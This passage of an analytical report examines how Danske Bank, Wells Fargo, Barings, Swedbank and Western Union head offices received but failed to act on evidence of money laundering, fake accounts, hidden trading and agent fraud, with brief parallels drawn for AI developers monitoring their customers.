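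The Executive Board responded with a review of the non-resident business. During the review, Business Banking, the division in charge of the Baltics since 2012, remarked that "over-normal profit is usually a warning sign, superior service or not". The compliance department found that the volume of payments was larger than it had expected and questioned the presence of unregulated intermediaries. But local management carried out much of the review, and the management directly above the branch forwarded it with the assurance that controls were "resilient".

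At a meeting on 23 October an Executive Board member said Danske did more of this business than its peers and might need to reduce it. Borgen, who had become chief executive the month before, spoke of "the need for a middle ground" and wanted to continue the discussion elsewhere. Bruun & Hjejle found no sign that this discussion took place, and Borgen could not recall what middle ground he had meant. The pressure had eased in the meantime, because another correspondent bank seems to have agreed to take on the branch's payments. As far as the investigators could tell, the Board of Directors never heard about the first bank's departure.

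### The whistleblower and the auditors

The review was still unfinished when the whistleblower, who ran the branch's markets department, emailed Copenhagen on 27 December 2013. In 2012 he had noticed that a customer registered in Britain had filed public accounts describing itself as dormant, although it held 965,418 dollars at the branch on the date of the accounts. He told colleagues, and the customer filed a correction showing about 25,000 dollars, which was also false. His email alleged that a branch employee had helped with the correction. The branch kept the customer for more than a year after learning of the first false filing. The whistleblower said he wrote directly to head office because he could not tell how far up in the branch people knew about it.

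Group Internal Audit sent staff from outside the branch and wrote two letters to members of the Executive Board, on 13 January and 7 February 2014. The auditors could not identify the source of the money or the real owners of customers' companies. An employee explained to three of them that identifying the owners could cause problems for clients if the Russian authorities asked for information. When Borgen saw the draft findings, he told colleagues to consider stopping new business at once and winding down the rest. A compliance officer later said the branch's audit reports had been green "all the time until a new auditor from Group stopped by".

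For a few days in February 2014, the centre had the information, believed it and meant to act. On 7 February a working group resolved to accept no new offshore customers until after an independent review. On 11 February it made exceptions for existing customers of the group and for others with a "valid reason". The next day it let known owners open accounts in the name of new companies, partly because of "the competitive environment". On 14 February it heard that the intermediary business had closed, but some intermediaries continued to make payments. The working group discussed disciplinary action but took none. The compliance department advised against informing the authorities because "we do not yet have any suspicion of money laundering".

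The inquiry into the whistleblower's allegations was narrowed in a similar way. The legal department hired outside consultants to investigate possible misconduct by senior staff, but two members of the Executive Board overruled the department. The task went to the compliance department with a "full list" of allegations that left out collusion between staff and customers and the whistleblower's concerns about a group of Danish limited partnerships. In June the compliance department recorded five allegations as true, two as still under examination and seven as unverified or only partly verified. By October, Group Internal Audit was endorsing a statement from Business Banking that "all" the allegations had been investigated.

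Head office left the review of existing customers to the branch. The customers' own account managers wrote the assessments, and a committee that included branch managers decided which customers could stay. Under the review, the branch had ended relations with 853 customers, 23% of the portfolio, by the end of January 2015. Bruun & Hjejle argue that a proper review would also have examined past payments.

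Information also thinned out on its way to the top, as the following table shows.

| Information in 2014 | Some executives and staff at head office | Executive Board as a whole | Audit Committee of the Board of Directors | Full Board of Directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower's emails | Received them | Heard about them in January | Heard in January of an investigation, but not what had prompted it | Heard about the case in April |
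| Internal audit letters | Received them | Detailed summary in April | Detailed summary in April | Summary in April |
| Consultants' report listing 17 serious control failings | Received it | Some findings | Brief summary | General account of steps under way |
| Estonian supervisor's draft inspection report, September | Received an English summary | Heard that there was "no cause for panic" | Heard of "rather harsh language" | Nothing until January 2015 |

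The summaries lost detail, but it mattered more that at almost every step they came with an assurance that somebody was already dealing with the problem. The September report is the clearest example. The Estonian supervisor suspected that "economic interests prevail" over proper checks at the branch, and a compliance employee in Copenhagen called the report's summary close to the worst he or she had ever read. The branch rejected 28 of the supervisor's 35 observations and fully accepted one. Head office correctly noted that the report described the position at the end of 2013, before the new measures, and discounted it for that reason, even though most of the customers were still there.

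In early 2015 the branch still planned to keep most of these customers. Outside pressure changed that. In July the bank that cleared most of the branch's dollar payments said it was not comfortable with some of them. It then reviewed ten of the branch's large dollar customers. It was uncomfortable with four, another five did business with customers it was uncomfortable with, and it considered one "okay". The Estonian supervisor issued formal orders the same month. The branch closed its international department in December, two years after the whistleblower's first email.

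### Joining the records

The later investigators found far more suspicious customers than the branch had found, largely because they compared customers with one another. They first put the branch's customer data and 87 million payments on one software platform and added outside information. They widened the search beyond the portfolio to every customer with a foreign address, contact detail or owner, which brought the total in scope to about 15,000. They classed a customer as suspicious if they found grounds for suspicion and could not disprove them.

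For the roughly 6,200 customers examined by September 2018, the main reasons for suspicion were as follows, with each customer counted once.

| Main reason for suspicion | Customers, approximately |
|---|---|
| Shared addresses or other details already identified as suspicious | 3,500 |
| Published revenue very different from payments through the account | 1,700 |
| Public links to known laundering schemes | 500 |
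| Other suspicious features or behaviour | 450 |
| Payments with suspicious parties at other banks | 50 |

A company with a plausible owner and a tidy file can look harmless by itself, but less so if hundreds of others give the same address and some share its phone number or email. The 53 Danish partnerships under investigation gave only seven addresses, all in Copenhagen, and most had the same directors. The investigators found all 53 suspicious. The whistleblower had warned about this type of company, which the "full list" omitted. AI developers also have to deal with clusters of accounts that look unrelated until someone compares their details.

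Over the nine years, the branch had reported 653 of the portfolio's customers to the Estonian authorities. The gap between that number and the later investigators' count somewhat overstates the branch's negligence, because the investigators had hindsight, lists of companies from press reports and a large staff, and they used a low threshold. A shared address proves little by itself, since many honest companies use the address of the agent who set them up. Still, the branch had its customers' addresses and phone numbers all along and needed no special powers to compare them. The second reason in the table rests on comparing a company's published accounts with its bank balance, as the whistleblower had done for a single company in 2012.

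The figures also cast doubt on both explanations of the branch's 30% share of Estonia's suspicious activity reports. The portfolio accounted for about 13% of the reports the branch filed between 2007 and 2015, but about 30% of the inquiries it received from the authorities. If the proportion of reports was similar in 2010, most of that year's reports concerned other customers, so they showed neither high standards towards the riskiest customers nor simply a large number of such customers. The Executive Board would have learned more from a breakdown by type of customer than it did from the total.

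### The bank's account under test

Danske Bank concedes on its website that it reacted "too late and too slowly". It attributes this to a lack of attention and knowledge, the branch's separate IT systems, and apparent concealment by employees in Estonia. There is evidence of concealment. The investigators judged 42 employees and agents suspicious, and the bank reported eight former employees to the police. Estonian police detained ten former employees in December 2018.

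The Danish FSA accepts that branch staff hid violations but does not think this excuses head office. Some executives should have realised in early 2014 that the bank's answers of 2012 and 2013 had been misleading, but nobody corrected them until January 2015. Danish law did not require a correction, so the FSA could not punish the omission. The bank also failed to investigate signs that branch staff were colluding with customers, and took more than a year and a half after the whistleblower's report to replace the branch's management.

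The bank's leaders told the supervisor that they did not know how far the conclusions of the Estonian inspections of 2007 and 2009 had reached management in Copenhagen. But Bruun & Hjejle show that the compliance department received English summaries of both within weeks.

The two reports also judge the leadership differently. Bruun & Hjejle found that the directors had not breached their legal duties. The supervisor reprimanded both boards for how they had governed the branch, but saw no basis for removing anyone as unfit. The reports also differ on Borgen's warning to the Board of Directors in June 2014 that a hurried exit could lower the sale price. Bruun & Hjejle took him to mean the Baltic business in general, whereas the supervisor stressed how much he knew by then about the branch's failings.

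The supervisor has a reputation to defend. Critics had accused it of trusting Danske Bank too readily, and its chairman from 2016 to 2018 was a former Danske finance chief whom its decision criticised, though he took no part in the case. But its report includes an example that supports the critics. In November 2012 it confirmed, based on information from the bank, that Danske had complied with its orders on money laundering in Denmark. An inspection in 2015 showed that Danske had not complied with several of them, and the bank accepted a fine of 12.5 million kroner. Those controls were in Denmark, so the Estonian branch's separate IT platform and files in Russian cannot fully explain the bank's wrong answers.

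In February 2019 the Estonian supervisor ordered Danske Bank to leave the country, and the bank ended its banking business there that October. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty in New York to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit about two billion dollars. It also settled with the American securities regulator and the Danish prosecutors, and the American court placed it on probation for three years, until December 2025. Bruun & Hjejle mainly describe reassurances to Danske's own boards and to supervisors. In its plea, the bank admitted that it had also misled its American correspondent banks, which were in a position to cut the branch off. It had misled them about the branch's customers and controls in order to keep its access to dollar payments.

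## Wells Fargo's control staff, who saw cases but not the pattern

Separate systems and files in Russian made it hard for Danske Bank's head office to monitor its Estonian branch. Wells Fargo's head office had neither problem, since its branches were in the United States and it held their account data, personnel files and records of internal investigations. Yet for more than a decade, some employees opened accounts and ordered cards that customers had not asked for. The chief executive was reassured by the number of people the bank dismissed for "sales integrity" violations, which by 2013 was about a thousand a year.

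The employees worked for the Community Bank, Wells Fargo's retail division, which Carrie Tolstedt ran from 2007 to 2016. In September 2016 Wells Fargo settled with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney, and its independent directors began an investigation. According to their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), the law firm Shearman & Sterling held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. FTI Consulting, a forensic data firm, analysed the bank's accounts and personnel records. The lawyers also read 1,341 files on employees who had lost their jobs over sales misconduct. They chose a large share of managers, so the files are better evidence of how misconduct spread than of how common each kind was. Tolstedt, her former head of personnel and the former head of internal investigations all declined to be interviewed.

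### Goals that half the regions would miss

The Community Bank's leaders wanted branches to sell more checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards every year. They often knew the goals were out of reach. People in the bank called the sales plans "50/50 plans" because the leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily and monthly "Motivator" reports ranked managers' areas by sales, and scorecards let employees compare their own sales with the plan at any time.

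Each year's goal built on the previous year's sales, including accounts that customers never used. A region that had met its goal with these accounts, which some managers called "junk", needed even more of them the next year.

The pressure was greatest in January, when the "Jump into January" campaign, begun in 2003, set higher daily targets. Bankers listed friends and relatives to sell to, and often held back accounts in December so that they would count in January. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed a gauntlet, and branch managers had to run through it to a whiteboard and report their number of sales. Many regional leaders objected to the campaign, but one witness said Tolstedt was "scared to death" that ending it could hurt sales for the whole year. In 2013 the bank replaced it with a three-month campaign that some witnesses considered little more than the old one renamed.

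Arizona got a new head in 2007 and rose from last to first in the regional rankings within two years. She held several calls a day about sales, and witnesses said she or her subordinates encouraged bankers to sell customers duplicate accounts. Tolstedt held her up as a model, and other regional leaders went to study her methods. Such a sudden rise could also have prompted an inspection. Arizona later turned out to have more accounts with suspicious deposits than any state except California.

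### Pressure more than pay

Bonuses for branch staff were modest. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Dismissed employees seldom mentioned bonuses when they explained what they had done. They talked about sales pressure and goals, and other sources describe many employees who feared for their jobs. The directors acknowledge that people caught cheating may prefer to blame their boss rather than admit to greed, but other evidence also pointed to pressure as the main cause.

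This complicates Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory, which concerns pay. But the threat of dismissal can work much like a commission if it also depends on the number of sales. Abolishing only the bonuses would have left that threat in place. Wells Fargo abolished the sales goals themselves in October 2016.

In a 2004 email, Tolstedt warned John Stumpf, later the chief executive, that rewarding bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

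### The funding rate

The Community Bank could have noticed the problem from its *funding rate*, the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers deposited more than a trivial amount. The rate was about 90% in 2005, fell below 80% in 2012 and was above 95% by 2016.

One empty account means little, since people open accounts and then change their minds. But there is no obvious reason for customers to have become twice as likely to do so in seven years. Every year from 2008, the January funding rate was also below the monthly average. Customers may have less money to deposit after Christmas, but January was when the targets were highest.

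Internal complaints followed a similar trend. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, and nearly tripled per employee. Unlike the funding rate, these counts depend partly on how willing people are to report misconduct and how hard anybody looks for it. The later fall in allegations is harder to interpret because the bank paused its active search for violations in late 2013. Its personnel director wanted to find the root cause before more people lost their jobs. Patricia Callahan, the chief administrative officer, also wrote that they were trying to limit further dismissals while "hoping the LA Times story doesn't become national".

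The Community Bank's leaders treated the funding rate as a minimum standard. From 2010, a district manager whose rate was below 85% could lose part of their bonus. The bank's Arizona head told one manager to keep branches above 87.5% and warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Many witnesses said that Matthew Raphaelson, who set the sales goals with Tolstedt, thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one.

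The leaders called unwanted products "slippage". In August 2012 a member of Raphaelson's team wrote that slippage included both honest mistakes, like buying a bread maker and never using it, and products that staff should never have sold. He expected the two to be hard to separate. The bank could have started by calling a sample of customers with empty accounts, although some employees were entering false phone numbers to stop it from surveying their customers.

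The bank gained little directly from the unfunded accounts. FTI found that only 1.7% of those opened between May 2011 and July 2015 incurred charges that the bank did not reverse. Leaving out all the unfunded accounts would have lowered the bank's reported cross-selling figure, roughly the number of products per customer, by at most 0.02 in any quarter, for example from 6.16 to 6.14 at the end of 2013. The leaders feared losing the good sales that they thought the same pressure produced.

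Once the funding rate affected rewards, employees also had a reason to fake it. In "simulated funding", they moved a customer's money into a new account, or briefly deposited their own, to make the account look used. The accounting firm PwC later identified about 1.5 million accounts where this might have happened. Los Angeles had the most such accounts per employee, yet from 2009 its funding rate was better than the Community Bank's average, even after FTI removed the suspect accounts. The rate was therefore a useful warning for the Community Bank as a whole but a poor guide to individual regions. The rate's recovery after 2013 was probably mostly genuine, because the number of suspect accounts also fell from late 2013 until PwC's data end in July 2015.

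### One case at a time

Wells Fargo's businesses had a motto, "run it like you own it", and largely controlled their own risk and personnel staff. Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's risk officer, reported to Tolstedt and only secondarily to the central risk department. The bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could not order the Community Bank to change anything. In September 2012, Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, told him that the sales goals were unrealistic. Tolstedt then told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin.

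But much of the evidence was already outside Tolstedt's control, in central departments that each handled it for their own purposes. The directors' report calls this a "transactional" approach.

Employment lawyers asked what it would cost if a dismissed employee sued, and by that measure the sales integrity cases were minor. In 2013 the head of their section requested a breakdown, which showed that all such cases from the previous year and a half had settled for less than a million dollars. Personnel staff recorded dismissals, complaints, training and turnover, but had no way to combine what they knew about sales misconduct.

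In December 2013, internal auditors rated the bank's procedures for detecting misconduct "Effective" because staff were finding violations, investigating them and dismissing the people responsible. By this reasoning, a rise in dismissals could count as evidence that the procedures were working. In 2012, auditors had also found the bonus plans balanced, mainly from reading the plan documents. They had not asked any bankers how the plans affected them.

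In July 2012, Michael Bacon, the head of internal investigations, told senior auditors about "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". They did not follow it up, and one of them assumed Bacon was already doing so.

An investigator can close a file after establishing that an employee broke a rule, without asking why so many others have broken it too. Firing the employee also removes someone who could have explained why. When Shearman & Sterling's lawyers reviewed the files as a set, they found that employees repeatedly cited sales pressure as their reason. An AI developer that bans abusive accounts one at a time could miss a common cause in the same way, especially if it judges its enforcement by the number of bans.

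In 2002 investigators found that almost an entire branch in Colorado had cheated during a sales promotion. The bank's insurance required it to dismiss dishonest employees, but that would have emptied the branch, so the bank obtained an exception from the insurer. Because nearly everyone in the branch took part, this case alone suggested that the problem went beyond a few dishonest individuals. A task force nevertheless decided to train employees better and then "hold them strictly accountable". Callahan, who had dealt with the case, remembered it as young employees gaming a bonus scheme without affecting customers, and later interpreted new reports in that light. In fact, some of those employees had issued debit cards without customers' consent.

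In August 2004 a manager in internal investigations did add up the cases, and reported that they had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and dismissals from 21 to 223. The report concluded that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared for their jobs if they missed them. Two other banks had greatly reduced such dismissals by changing their sales incentives. The report recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing the goals, and that it stop threatening to dismiss employees who missed them.

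The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and personnel staff, among others. Four months later, a task force sent Tolstedt and Callahan a memo about its work but left out the report's content. The central departments had therefore known about the pattern at least once, twelve years before the bank abolished the goals.

### A reassuring one per cent

In November 2013, after the first *Los Angeles Times* article about the misconduct, Stumpf asked how many people the bank was dismissing for it, and the answer was about 1% of the Community Bank's employees a year. He and Tolstedt took this to mean that nearly everyone else was behaving properly. Raphaelson found a similar figure "mind boggling" because it was so low.

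But the 1% included only people the bank had caught. If it caught, say, one offender in five, 5% of employees would have been cheating. And since different people lost their jobs each year, the share of employees involved over several years was larger than the share in any single year.

Russ Anderson still defends the number of dismissals. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she says the bank dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years, which is less than one per branch per year. She is right, since the bank had about 6,000 branches and so dismissed roughly one person per branch every six years. But the average hides the clusters in Los Angeles and Arizona, and it doesn't show whether the problem was growing. The bank's own records could have shown that it was, because dismissals and resignations per employee over sales misconduct quadrupled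 between early 2007 and late 2013.

Many people at head office openly considered a thousand dismissals a year tolerable for such a large bank, which fits Vaughan's account of how warnings come to seem normal. Some of Russ Anderson's conduct doesn't fit that account. When central risk staff wanted an internal presentation to describe the current state of the problem, she wrote that she would "rather we did that verbally" because regulators would see the slides.

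Stumpf kept defending the 1% after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank in May 2015. He wrote to a colleague that some people had done wrong, "and that is called life. This is not systemic."

### How 2,500 departures became 230

Two days after he sent that email, the board's risk committee met to discuss the lawsuit. Stumpf had told the team preparing the presentation to include the number of employees dismissed. One draft gave a figure of about 1% for 2013 and 2014, but a lawyer asked what it was based on, and it was removed during a conference call. None of the participants interviewed by investigators could remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had argued that the figure was unreliable. Bacon's former department had defended its data, which showed 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

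The committee heard that 230 people had lost their jobs. That number came from a single investigation, which started in Southern California and later expanded to other regions. Investigators had identified suspects by looking for people with 50 violations involving changed phone numbers in three months. The number was accurate for that investigation but was less than a tenth of the total for the two years. Directors left the meeting thinking the problem was largely confined to Southern California.

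| When | What staff had counted | What directors heard |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 935 dismissals and resignations in 2011, and 1,142 in 2012 | Sales misconduct appeared in audit committee papers among other staff offences, but not as a notable risk |
| April 2014 | About 1,000 dismissals in 2013 | Sales practices were a focus for the risk department |
| May 2015 | 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013, and 1,293 in 2014 | The risk committee heard of 230 |
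| May 2016 | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015, on a later count | The audit committee received these figures |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 dismissals from January 2011 to March 2016 | The full board learned the total from a regulator's settlement |

Somebody deleted a figure that the chief executive had requested, whereas in Williamson's model information is lost simply by passing from layer to layer. There were obstacles outside Tolstedt's division too. Loughlin and the personnel director both heard the figure of about 1,000 at a management meeting in April 2014, and both objected to it or to the Community Bank's response, but the directors did not hear of large-scale dismissals until May 2015. By December 2014 Loughlin believed that the Community Bank had made good progress. He told the chair of the risk committee that there was a "good story" on sales practices, but that he did not think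 the committee wanted to hear good stories. The chair asked to hear it anyway. In February 2015, three months before the lawsuit, management lowered the risk rating from "High" to "Medium".

### Directors who investigated their own board

The independent directors were judging events they had taken part in. Enrique Hernandez, one of the four who oversaw the investigation, chaired the risk committee that was given the figure of 230. Another, Stephen Sanger, had been the board's lead independent director. The law firm had no previous involvement, but it reported to these four, and all the independent directors approved the report. They concluded that management had misinformed the board, and their report repeatedly shows Hernandez asking difficult questions.

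They did admit that the board should have centralised risk staff sooner, demanded more concrete plans from management, and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. According to later sections of the report, the audit committee's papers had mentioned sales "gaming" since at least 2002. In December 2015 Hernandez and Sanger told Stumpf that Tolstedt could no longer lead the Community Bank effectively, but in February 2016 the board's pay committee accepted his advice to treat her like the other senior executives, and she stayed until July.

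*Uniquely Flawed* (2020), a staff report by House Financial Services Committee Republicans, judged the board more harshly. It found that the directors were slow to see both how large the bank's problems were and that management could not solve them. Its main evidence concerns the years after the scandal, when the board promoted Tim Sloan, a 29-year veteran of the bank, to chief executive. Karen Peetz, who joined the board in 2017 and chaired its risk committee, resigned in January 2019, partly because other directors were unwilling to hold management to account. She told the staff that the board should have removed Sloan and others sooner.

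This makes it more likely that the directors had understated their part in the earlier failure, but it is only indirect evidence. The staff report cites the directors' report several times for the years before 2016. It also has a political purpose, since it blames regulators of the Obama administration and praises those of the Trump administration. Still, it reports that an outside supervisor had evidence of the pattern and took no meaningful action. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had information that sales violations were the most common reason for internal complaints and dismissals at the bank.

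### The auditors' missing audit

The OCC later brought cases against 11 former executives. Eight settled for a total of about $43 million, including $17.5 million from Stumpf and $1.25 million from Loughlin. Tolstedt also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The other three cases went to a long administrative hearing. In January 2025 the OCC ordered the former chief auditor, David Julian, to pay $7 million, his deputy Paul McLinko $1.5 million, and Russ Anderson $10 million.

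The directors had described auditors who tested procedures and left root causes to others. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) went further. It found that both auditors had received repeated reports about sales misconduct from early 2013, but that their department did not audit account opening in branches for signs of it between 2014 and 2016. Julian told the board's audit committee that audits in 2014 had covered sales conduct, but those audits had examined telephone and online sales. In October 2015 the auditors removed branch sales practices from a planned audit, yet Julian's reports to the committee in November 2015 and February 2016 still described sales practices as part of that audit's focus. He testified that he did not learn of the change until March 2016.

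Julian argued that his department had monitored the business in other ways, and that this was appropriate while the bank was changing its controls. The OCC replied that such monitoring did not test whether the controls worked. After the settlements of September 2016, Julian had written in an email that he would like to say "we tested for activity like this" in the Community Bank, but "I don't think we did".

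In its summary of the Russ Anderson decision, the OCC (2025) said she had played down the misconduct and given its examiners false or incomplete information. She denies the allegations and says Wells Fargo was no different from other banks.

The OCC later reduced or dropped all three penalties. In April 2025 the OCC (2025) announced that Julian would pay $100,000 and McLinko $50,000, which ended their appeal. Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reports that neither admitted wrongdoing. Russ Anderson settled that October and paid nothing. According to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025), her consent order replaced the January decision and lifted her ban from banking, though she must show the order to any bank that hires her.

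The settlements came under new leadership at the OCC and before an appeals court had ruled, so they neither confirm nor refute the January findings. An OCC spokesperson told American Banker that every case had been warranted, while Russ Anderson's lawyers said the case never had merit. The OCC, like the directors, was also judging a failure that it could have noticed itself. The emails and the auditors' testimony are stronger evidence than the OCC's conclusions about recklessness, and they leave little doubt that the auditors knew of the problem and did not test for it in the branches.

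## Whether the findings hold for other banks, sales agents and app developers

Danske Bank and Wells Fargo both owned the units where the misconduct happened, and both head offices had evidence of it for years before they acted. Two cases cannot show whether that is typical, so this section compares them with four others where conditions were different. At the British bank Barings, a single trader hid his losses, most of which built up within weeks. Swedbank had the same kind of customers in Estonia as Danske Bank, but its auditors were more critical. Western Union and Facebook worked through outside companies, as AI developers do.

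### Barings and the cash requests

Barings collapsed in February 1995 because of losses at a subsidiary in Singapore that traded on exchanges there and in Japan. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the British government announced an inquiry the day after administrators took over. The inquiry's findings appeared that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

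Nick Leeson, the trader who made the losses, controlled both dealing and settlement in Singapore. Dealers buy and sell, while settlement staff confirm each trade, enter it in the books and arrange payment. Banks normally keep the two jobs apart so that a dealer cannot hide a bad trade. The people who should have noticed Leeson's hidden trades therefore worked for him, much as the compliance staff at Danske Bank's Estonian branch answered to its head.

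Leeson could hide trades, but he still needed cash from London to fund them. A futures exchange requires traders to deposit cash, called margin, and to add more when their contracts lose value. Head office in London believed that he mostly bought contracts in either Japan or Singapore and sold matching ones in the other, which should carry little risk. Yet it kept sending him cash without being able to explain why he needed it. London made the payments itself, so no layer of managers had filtered out this warning sign. Some requests may have looked plausible, since a trader who is gaining in Japan and losing in Singapore still needs cash in Singapore immediately. But London could have held back the next payment until someone had matched the requests to actual trades.

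Barings had little time to react. Leeson traded without authority for more than two years, but he ran up most of the losses in 1995 and a quarter of them on a single day, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. The loss stood at £827 million on 27 February and grew to £927 million once all the positions had closed. The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* noted that the early warning signals involved only a fraction of the sums eventually lost, so even an alert head office might have underestimated the danger. Stopping the trading over a small discrepancy would still have prevented most of the damage.

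Lord Eatwell, speaking in a parliamentary debate, cited Leeson's concealed trading and "a total management failure at Barings" from the inquiry's list of causes (Hansard, 1995). IMD's *The collapse of Barings Bank*, a business school teaching case, also points to pay that encouraged risk-taking.

### Swedbank's better-informed directors

Swedbank is based in Stockholm and owns subsidiaries in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. In February 2019 the Swedish broadcaster SVT alleged that customers there had made payments that looked like money laundering, and the bank hired the law firm Clifford Chance to investigate. The firm's *Report of Investigation on Swedbank AB (publ)* (2020) describes conduct much like that at Danske Bank's branch. The Estonian and Latvian subsidiaries actively sought high-risk foreign customers until 2016. Some Estonian staff knew that the owners on file were not the real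 ones. They kept ownership details for certain customers on paper in a safe or locked drawer, outside the bank's databases.

The Estonian subsidiary also accepted customers whom another bank in the country had dropped in 2015 because of money-laundering risk. Clifford Chance does not name that bank, but Danske Bank was closing its non-resident business in Estonia that year.

The two banks differed most in what their leaders knew. Danske Bank's internal auditors gave the Estonian branch mostly good grades until 2014, so managers in Copenhagen could say their own checks had found little. Swedbank's auditors repeatedly reported serious weaknesses in its money-laundering controls to the board's audit committee, and the full board often received summaries. But the chief executive and other senior managers told the directors the problems were under control, and Clifford Chance found little sign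 in the full board's records that directors had challenged this. So better audits alone probably would not have been enough at Danske Bank either.

Swedbank's compliance department, with help from an outside law firm, had identified potentially serious legal risks. In some cases it did not tell the board in time, or did not tell the internal auditors or the managers of the subsidiary concerned. The directors knew that controls were weak, but not how serious the legal consequences for the bank might be.

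Swedbank's Baltic subsidiaries earned nearly a fifth of the group's profits and had more than 40% of its customers and employees. Its leaders, unlike Danske Bank's, could hardly argue that the Baltic business was too small to follow closely.

Swedbank acted before the scandal, but slowly. In 2016, when the leaked Panama Papers exposed the owners of many offshore companies, it began to shed high-risk customers. Clifford Chance ran 21 automated tests for suspicious payments. Payments that triggered at least three tests made up about 9.5% of the money entering the Estonian subsidiary in the last three quarters of 2014, and 1.1% in early 2019. Clifford Chance credits the chief executive of those years for this, but found that she had not given the remaining problems enough resources or urgency.

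The same tests produced the headline figure in City AM's *Swedbank money laundering report uncovers €37bn ‘high risk’ payments*. That figure adds €17.8 billion of incoming payments to €18.9 billion of outgoing ones, so it probably counts some of the money twice. Across the industry, fewer than 10% of such alerts typically lead to a report to the authorities. Clifford Chance did not conclude that Swedbank had laundered money, because it could not establish where customers' funds came from. Its report is much better evidence about the bank's controls than about how much of the money was dirty.

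After the broadcasts, Swedbank replaced its chief executive and most of its board. Orrick's *Record Anti-Money Laundering Fine Imposed on Swedbank* (2020) reports that the Swedish supervisor then fined the bank four billion kronor, about $386 million, in March 2020.

### Western Union's agents

Western Union transfers money through about 550,000 agent locations around the world, mostly banks, post offices and small shops that it does not own. Fraudsters persuaded victims to send money to claim nonexistent lottery prizes or to help relatives supposedly in trouble abroad. Some agents took part, entering false names for the recipients and keeping a share. Under the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2017), Western Union forfeited $586 million and admitted that it had aided the fraud by keeping such agents on.

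Western Union could see more of its agents' activity than Danske Bank could see of its branch's, because every transfer ran through Western Union's own computers. It could also suspend any location when it chose. An AI developer whose customers use its model through an API is in a similar position.

From 2004 Western Union also kept a database of fraud complaints, each linked to the location that had paid out the money. *Western Union admits to aiding wire fraud, to pay $586 million* (Schectman and Bartz, 2017) reports that the company collected 550,928 complaints by 2015. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total value of the reported transfers at more than $630 million. That is about $50 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of the more than $85 billion that customers sent in 2014. Such a small share can look reassuring, as can Wells Fargo's 1% figure for dismissals.

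But the complaints were heavily concentrated. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, calculated from Western Union's documents that 137 of the company's 17,710 Mexican locations accounted for over 80% of reported fraud in Mexico in 2012. Western Union knew about such clusters, because from 2005 its security staff regularly circulated a list of locations with five or more complaints in 60 days. By 2012 one London agent had been on more than 73 of these lists and another on 63. The two agents and their related locations drew about 5,200 complaints.

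In April 2010 Western Union's compliance staff recommended suspending or terminating both agents, and a British colleague warned of "a huge financial loss". After talks with the sales side, the company only stopped the agents from paying out transfers from the United States, and it lifted that restriction after about three weeks. By mid-June one of the agents had paid out more transfers reported as fraud that year than any other Western Union agent worldwide. When a compliance officer proposed terminating the other, a senior sales executive replied, "Let's be careful here." Western Union ended that agent's contract in October 2012, but the first was still an agent in January 2017.

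Sales staff had a direct interest in keeping such agents, because their pay often depended on how much business the agents did. A 2008 compliance proposal had included a warning about this. The chief compliance officer supported the proposal but worried about the staff it would require, since "the more we look" the more they would find. Western Union did not adopt the proposal.

Western Union tried hard to keep a profitable agent who owned two New York shops that sold phone cards and accessories. The shops sent more than $1.6 billion between 2003 and 2011, nearly all of it to China. At least a quarter of the transfers looked as if customers had split larger sums to avoid identity checks. Western Union paid the owner a $250,000 bonus to renew the contracts. In 2010 the owner's sister, the compliance officer at one shop, admitted taking a bag of cash from a relative and inventing transactions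 to send it. Western Union suspended that shop for 24 days. It closed both shops in December 2011, after a bank that held their accounts began asking questions.

By 2012 Western Union had filed nearly 20,000 suspicious activity reports on customers' transfers through these two shops, but only two reports mentioned the shops' own role. An AI developer could make the same mistake by banning end users without checking which deployer or reseller they came through.

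The London agents' history is also evidence on whether ownership helps. They had worked under FEXCO, a company that managed agents for Western Union and was one-quarter owned by it. In February 2009 Western Union bought the rest of FEXCO's money-transfer business. Senior employees knew beforehand that FEXCO's British and Spanish agents accounted for nearly a fifth of all fraud losses reported since 2004. Western Union now managed these agents directly, but its enforcement was no stricter. An October 2010 compliance report found that the new unit had agreed to terminate only one location on the compliance staff's advice. Western Union had bought the business partly to increase revenue, so the purchase gave it more to lose by closing agents.

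Western Union at first responded to outside pressure by getting around the measurement. In April 2011 it agreed with the FTC to suspend any British agent immediately if reported fraud reached 5% of the agent's payouts within 30 days. Instead, it barred certain agents from paying out transfers from the United States. Nearly all recorded complaints came from American senders, so these agents could no longer reach the threshold, even if they kept cheating people elsewhere. Wells Fargo's employees had gamed the funding rate in a similar way.

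In 2004 a member of the security staff had proposed a simple rule that would, in effect, have suspended any location with 15 complaints in 120 days. Western Union never adopted it. The US Department of Justice calculates that the rule could have led to the suspension or termination of more than 2,000 locations and stopped over $174 million in reported fraud. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Final Judgment* (2017) imposed something similar 13 years later:

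- Two complaints about a location within 30 days require a full investigation, and Western Union must suspend the location if it has not finished within 14 days.
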